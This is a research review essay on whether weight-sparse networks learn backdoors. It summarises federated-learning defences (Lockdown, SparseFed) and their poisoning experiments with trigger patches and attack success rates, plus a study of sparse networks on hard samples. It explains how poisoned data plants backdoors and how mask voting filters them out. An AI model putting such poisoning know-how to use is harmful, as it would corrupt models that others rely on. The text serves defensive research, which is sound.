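No one seems to have poisoned a weight-sparse language model to see whether it learns a backdoor. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained such models by holding most weights at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For several simple tasks, they could isolate the small set of connections responsible and work out what it did. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), is also about interpretability. If a poisoned model did learn a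 backdoor, researchers might be able to examine the backdoor's connections directly. These models are still small, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### A fixed sparse mask in federated learning

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2023) ran the closest direct test in *Lockdown*, a paper on a defence for federated learning. In their main experiment, they train a ResNet-9 with 6.57 million weights on CIFAR-10 images spread over 40 simulated devices. Attackers control four devices, add a trigger to half of the images on them, and relabel those images as horses, so about 5% of all training images are poisoned.

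Lockdown gives each device its own sparse subnetwork, as *LotteryFL* does, but never trains a dense network first.

1. Every device starts with the same random mask, which removes 75% of the weights.
2. In each round, a device trains only the weights in its mask and drops a few of the smallest. Before the next round, it regrows the same number where its own data give the largest gradients, as in RigL.
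3. The server averages the devices' updates.
4. After 200 rounds, the server deletes every weight that appears in fewer than 20 of the 40 masks. The paper calls this consensus fusion.

In one variant, Huang and colleagues turned off the dropping and regrowth, so all 40 devices trained one network with the same fixed random mask. Because the masks never differed, the vote in step 4 could not single out weights that the attackers had trained. The table compares this network with dense ones. The second dense run in each setting comes from a separate experiment with Lockdown's sparsity set to zero, which Huang and colleagues treat as equivalent to ordinary dense training.

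| Images across devices | Network | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly mixed | Dense, first run | 91.0% | 66.1% |
| Evenly mixed | Dense, second run | 91.0% | 68.4% |
| Evenly mixed | 75% sparse, fixed mask | 90.5% | 49.4% |
| Unevenly mixed | Dense, first run | 88.8% | 86.4% |
| Unevenly mixed | Dense, second run | 89.1% | 70.3% |
| Unevenly mixed | 75% sparse, fixed mask | 88.5% | 85.3% |

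The sparse network learned the backdoor. With evenly mixed images, it classified 90.5% of ordinary test images correctly. Even if it had labeled every misclassified image a horse, it would have called fewer than 11% of non-horse images horses without the trigger. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 49%, so the trigger must account for at least 38 percentage points of that. Dense networks trained without poisoned data had an ASR below 2%.

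It is much less clear whether sparsity made the backdoor harder to learn. With evenly mixed images, ASR was 17 to 19 points lower in the sparse network. With unevenly mixed images, the sparse network's ASR was between those of the two dense runs, which differed by 16 points, so a gap of 17 points could easily be chance.

The poisoning rate also complicates the comparison between the dense and sparse networks. With evenly mixed data, the dense network's ASR was 20% when the attackers poisoned a fifth of their images, 66% when they poisoned half, and 95% when they poisoned four fifths. The sparse network was compared only at the one-half rate, where a slightly weaker attack could lower ASR a lot. At a higher rate, the two networks might have been indistinguishable.

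### Why Lockdown works

The complete Lockdown method reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 7.1% with evenly mixed images and 3.4% with unevenly mixed ones. Clean accuracy was 90.1% and 86.1%, respectively. Since the fixed mask was equally sparse but had a much higher ASR, sparsity alone can't explain the protection.

Very small differences between masks were enough to keep ASR low. ASR was 5.2% and 8.5% at the lowest nonzero rate of dropping and regrowth that Huang and colleagues tested. Each device swaps at most about 6,600 connections over the whole run at that rate, according to the paper's formula, or 0.4% of the 1.64 million it keeps. Huang and colleagues explain that training on an attacker's images favors a mask that keeps weights that detect the trigger, and that the final vote removes those weights because benign devices don't need them.

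A small network for handwritten digits illustrates this. The plus-shaped trigger is visible in the weights inside an attacker's mask, but not in those inside a benign device's mask. This is only one picture, but it is good evidence that poisoned data can steer a changing mask towards the trigger. When attackers kept their masks fixed, the defence mostly failed, with attack success rates of 63.5% and 86.3%.

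With evenly mixed images, ASR in the same paper fell from 68.4% with no sparsity to 61.1% at 20% sparsity, 10.9% at 50% and 3.0% at 90%. The fixed-mask result suggests that most of this fall came from the vote rather than from sparse training itself. A sparser mask leaves more positions where the attackers' masks can differ from the others, so the vote has more possible differences to act on.

Regrowth by gradient likewise gave a lower ASR than random regrowth, 1.4% against 13.0% with evenly mixed images. Gradients make the attackers' masks more distinctive, so the vote filters them out more easily. A network with one owner and one mask has no vote, and the same gradients could help the backdoor there, so this result doesn't show that RigL resists backdoors better than SET.

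The effect of the vote is also hard to isolate. Leaving it out raised ASR by up to 80 percentage points but also lowered clean accuracy by up to 60. Judging by the algorithm, the vote also deletes random starting weights that no device has trained, so leaving it out keeps these in the shared model and makes it partly broken as well as poisoned.

### Sparse updates to a dense network

*SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar et al., 2021) also uses sparsity to defend federated learning, but applies it to the updates. In each round, every device limits the size of its update, and the server averages the updates. The server then changes only the k weights with the largest accumulated updates, and saves the other accumulated updates for later rounds. For a ResNet-9 with about 7 million weights, k was 1,000. Different weights can change in each round, and the rest keep their values instead of being set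 to zero, so the final network is dense.

The reasoning is that attackers want to change different weights from the majority, so their changes seldom reach the top k. Panda and colleagues also derived a limit on how far an attack can move the final weights. For ordinary training it is

Λ(1 + dc)^Λ × ρ,

where d is the number of weights and ρ is the most that attackers can add in one round. Λ is the sum of the learning rates over all rounds, and c measures how strongly a change in the weights alters later gradients. Sparse updates replace d with 2k, here 2,000 instead of 7 million, and add a term to ρ for the part of each update that the server holds back.

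By this formula, a sparse network should also have a lower limit than a dense one, because its d is smaller. But the limit is on the distance between two sets of weights, and a backdoor may need only a small change in the weights. Panda and colleagues also note that their limit may not be tight.

With 2% of devices compromised, the attack succeeded on 4.6% of its targets on CIFAR-10, compared with 100% when the only defence was limiting the size of each device's update. But with k at 1,000 and no attackers, accuracy was 79.8%, compared with 90.0% for undefended training.

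Most of these attacks didn't use a trigger. On CIFAR-10, the attackers chose 500 images and tried to make the network mislabel them, which requires it to memorize exceptions instead of learning one shared pattern. On a dataset of handwritten characters, they tried to make the network read every 7 as a 1. SparseFed's results therefore provide little evidence about patch backdoors and no direct evidence about sparse networks.

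### Hard examples and easy triggers

Indirect evidence comes from research on how well sparse networks learn difficult data. *Are Sparse Neural Networks Better Hard Sample Learners?* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared dense networks with sparse ones produced by several methods, including SNIP and SET, at sparsities from 10% to 90%. The study made the training data difficult in three ways.

- They kept only the images that a previously trained network had found hardest.
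- They degraded the images with noise or blur.
- They altered each image slightly to increase the network's error, a method called adversarial training.

SNIP and SET often matched or beat the dense network, especially when there was little training data. When trained on the hardest 30% of images, they did considerably better at high sparsity than the dense network. When trained on all the degraded images, most sparse networks had an advantage mainly at lower sparsity. Xiao and colleagues suggest that very sparse networks may have too little capacity to learn from so many difficult images.

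A trigger makes an image easy, so this result doesn't show that sparse networks are better at learning backdoors. Xiao and colleagues measured difficulty as the distance between the network's predicted probabilities and the image's label, which counts as a probability of 1 for the labeled class and 0 for every other class. Suppose a poisoned image of a dog is labeled "car". Before the network learns the trigger, it might give "dog" 99% and "car" 1%, for a distance of √(0.99² + 0.99²) = 1.40, close to the maximum. Once it has learned the trigger, the probabilities are reversed and the distance is √(0.01² + 0.01²) = 0.014. Since the study scored images with an already trained network, selecting the hard examples would have thrown out most triggered images.

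The other two kinds of difficulty, noise and adversarial changes, also differ from a trigger. Xiao et al. explain in the supplement that they degraded training and test images in the same way. The noise hides the object without indicating a label, and the adversarial changes make the correct label harder to predict. A trigger, by contrast, predicts the attacker's label perfectly.

The study still provides useful evidence about capacity. A network that can learn a hundred classes from difficult photographs with 90% of its weights missing can very likely learn a simple patch. Sparse networks probably outperform dense ones here because they overfit less, which doesn't protect them against a pattern that works equally well on new images.

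The distribution of the remaining weights also helps the network learn the trigger. SNIP and SET left the early layers denser than the later ones, and Xiao and colleagues found that this usually improved accuracy when training started from scratch. Evci and colleagues likewise left the first layer completely dense and gave all other layers the same sparsity. An image network begins to detect a small patch in its early layers, which these methods leave densest.
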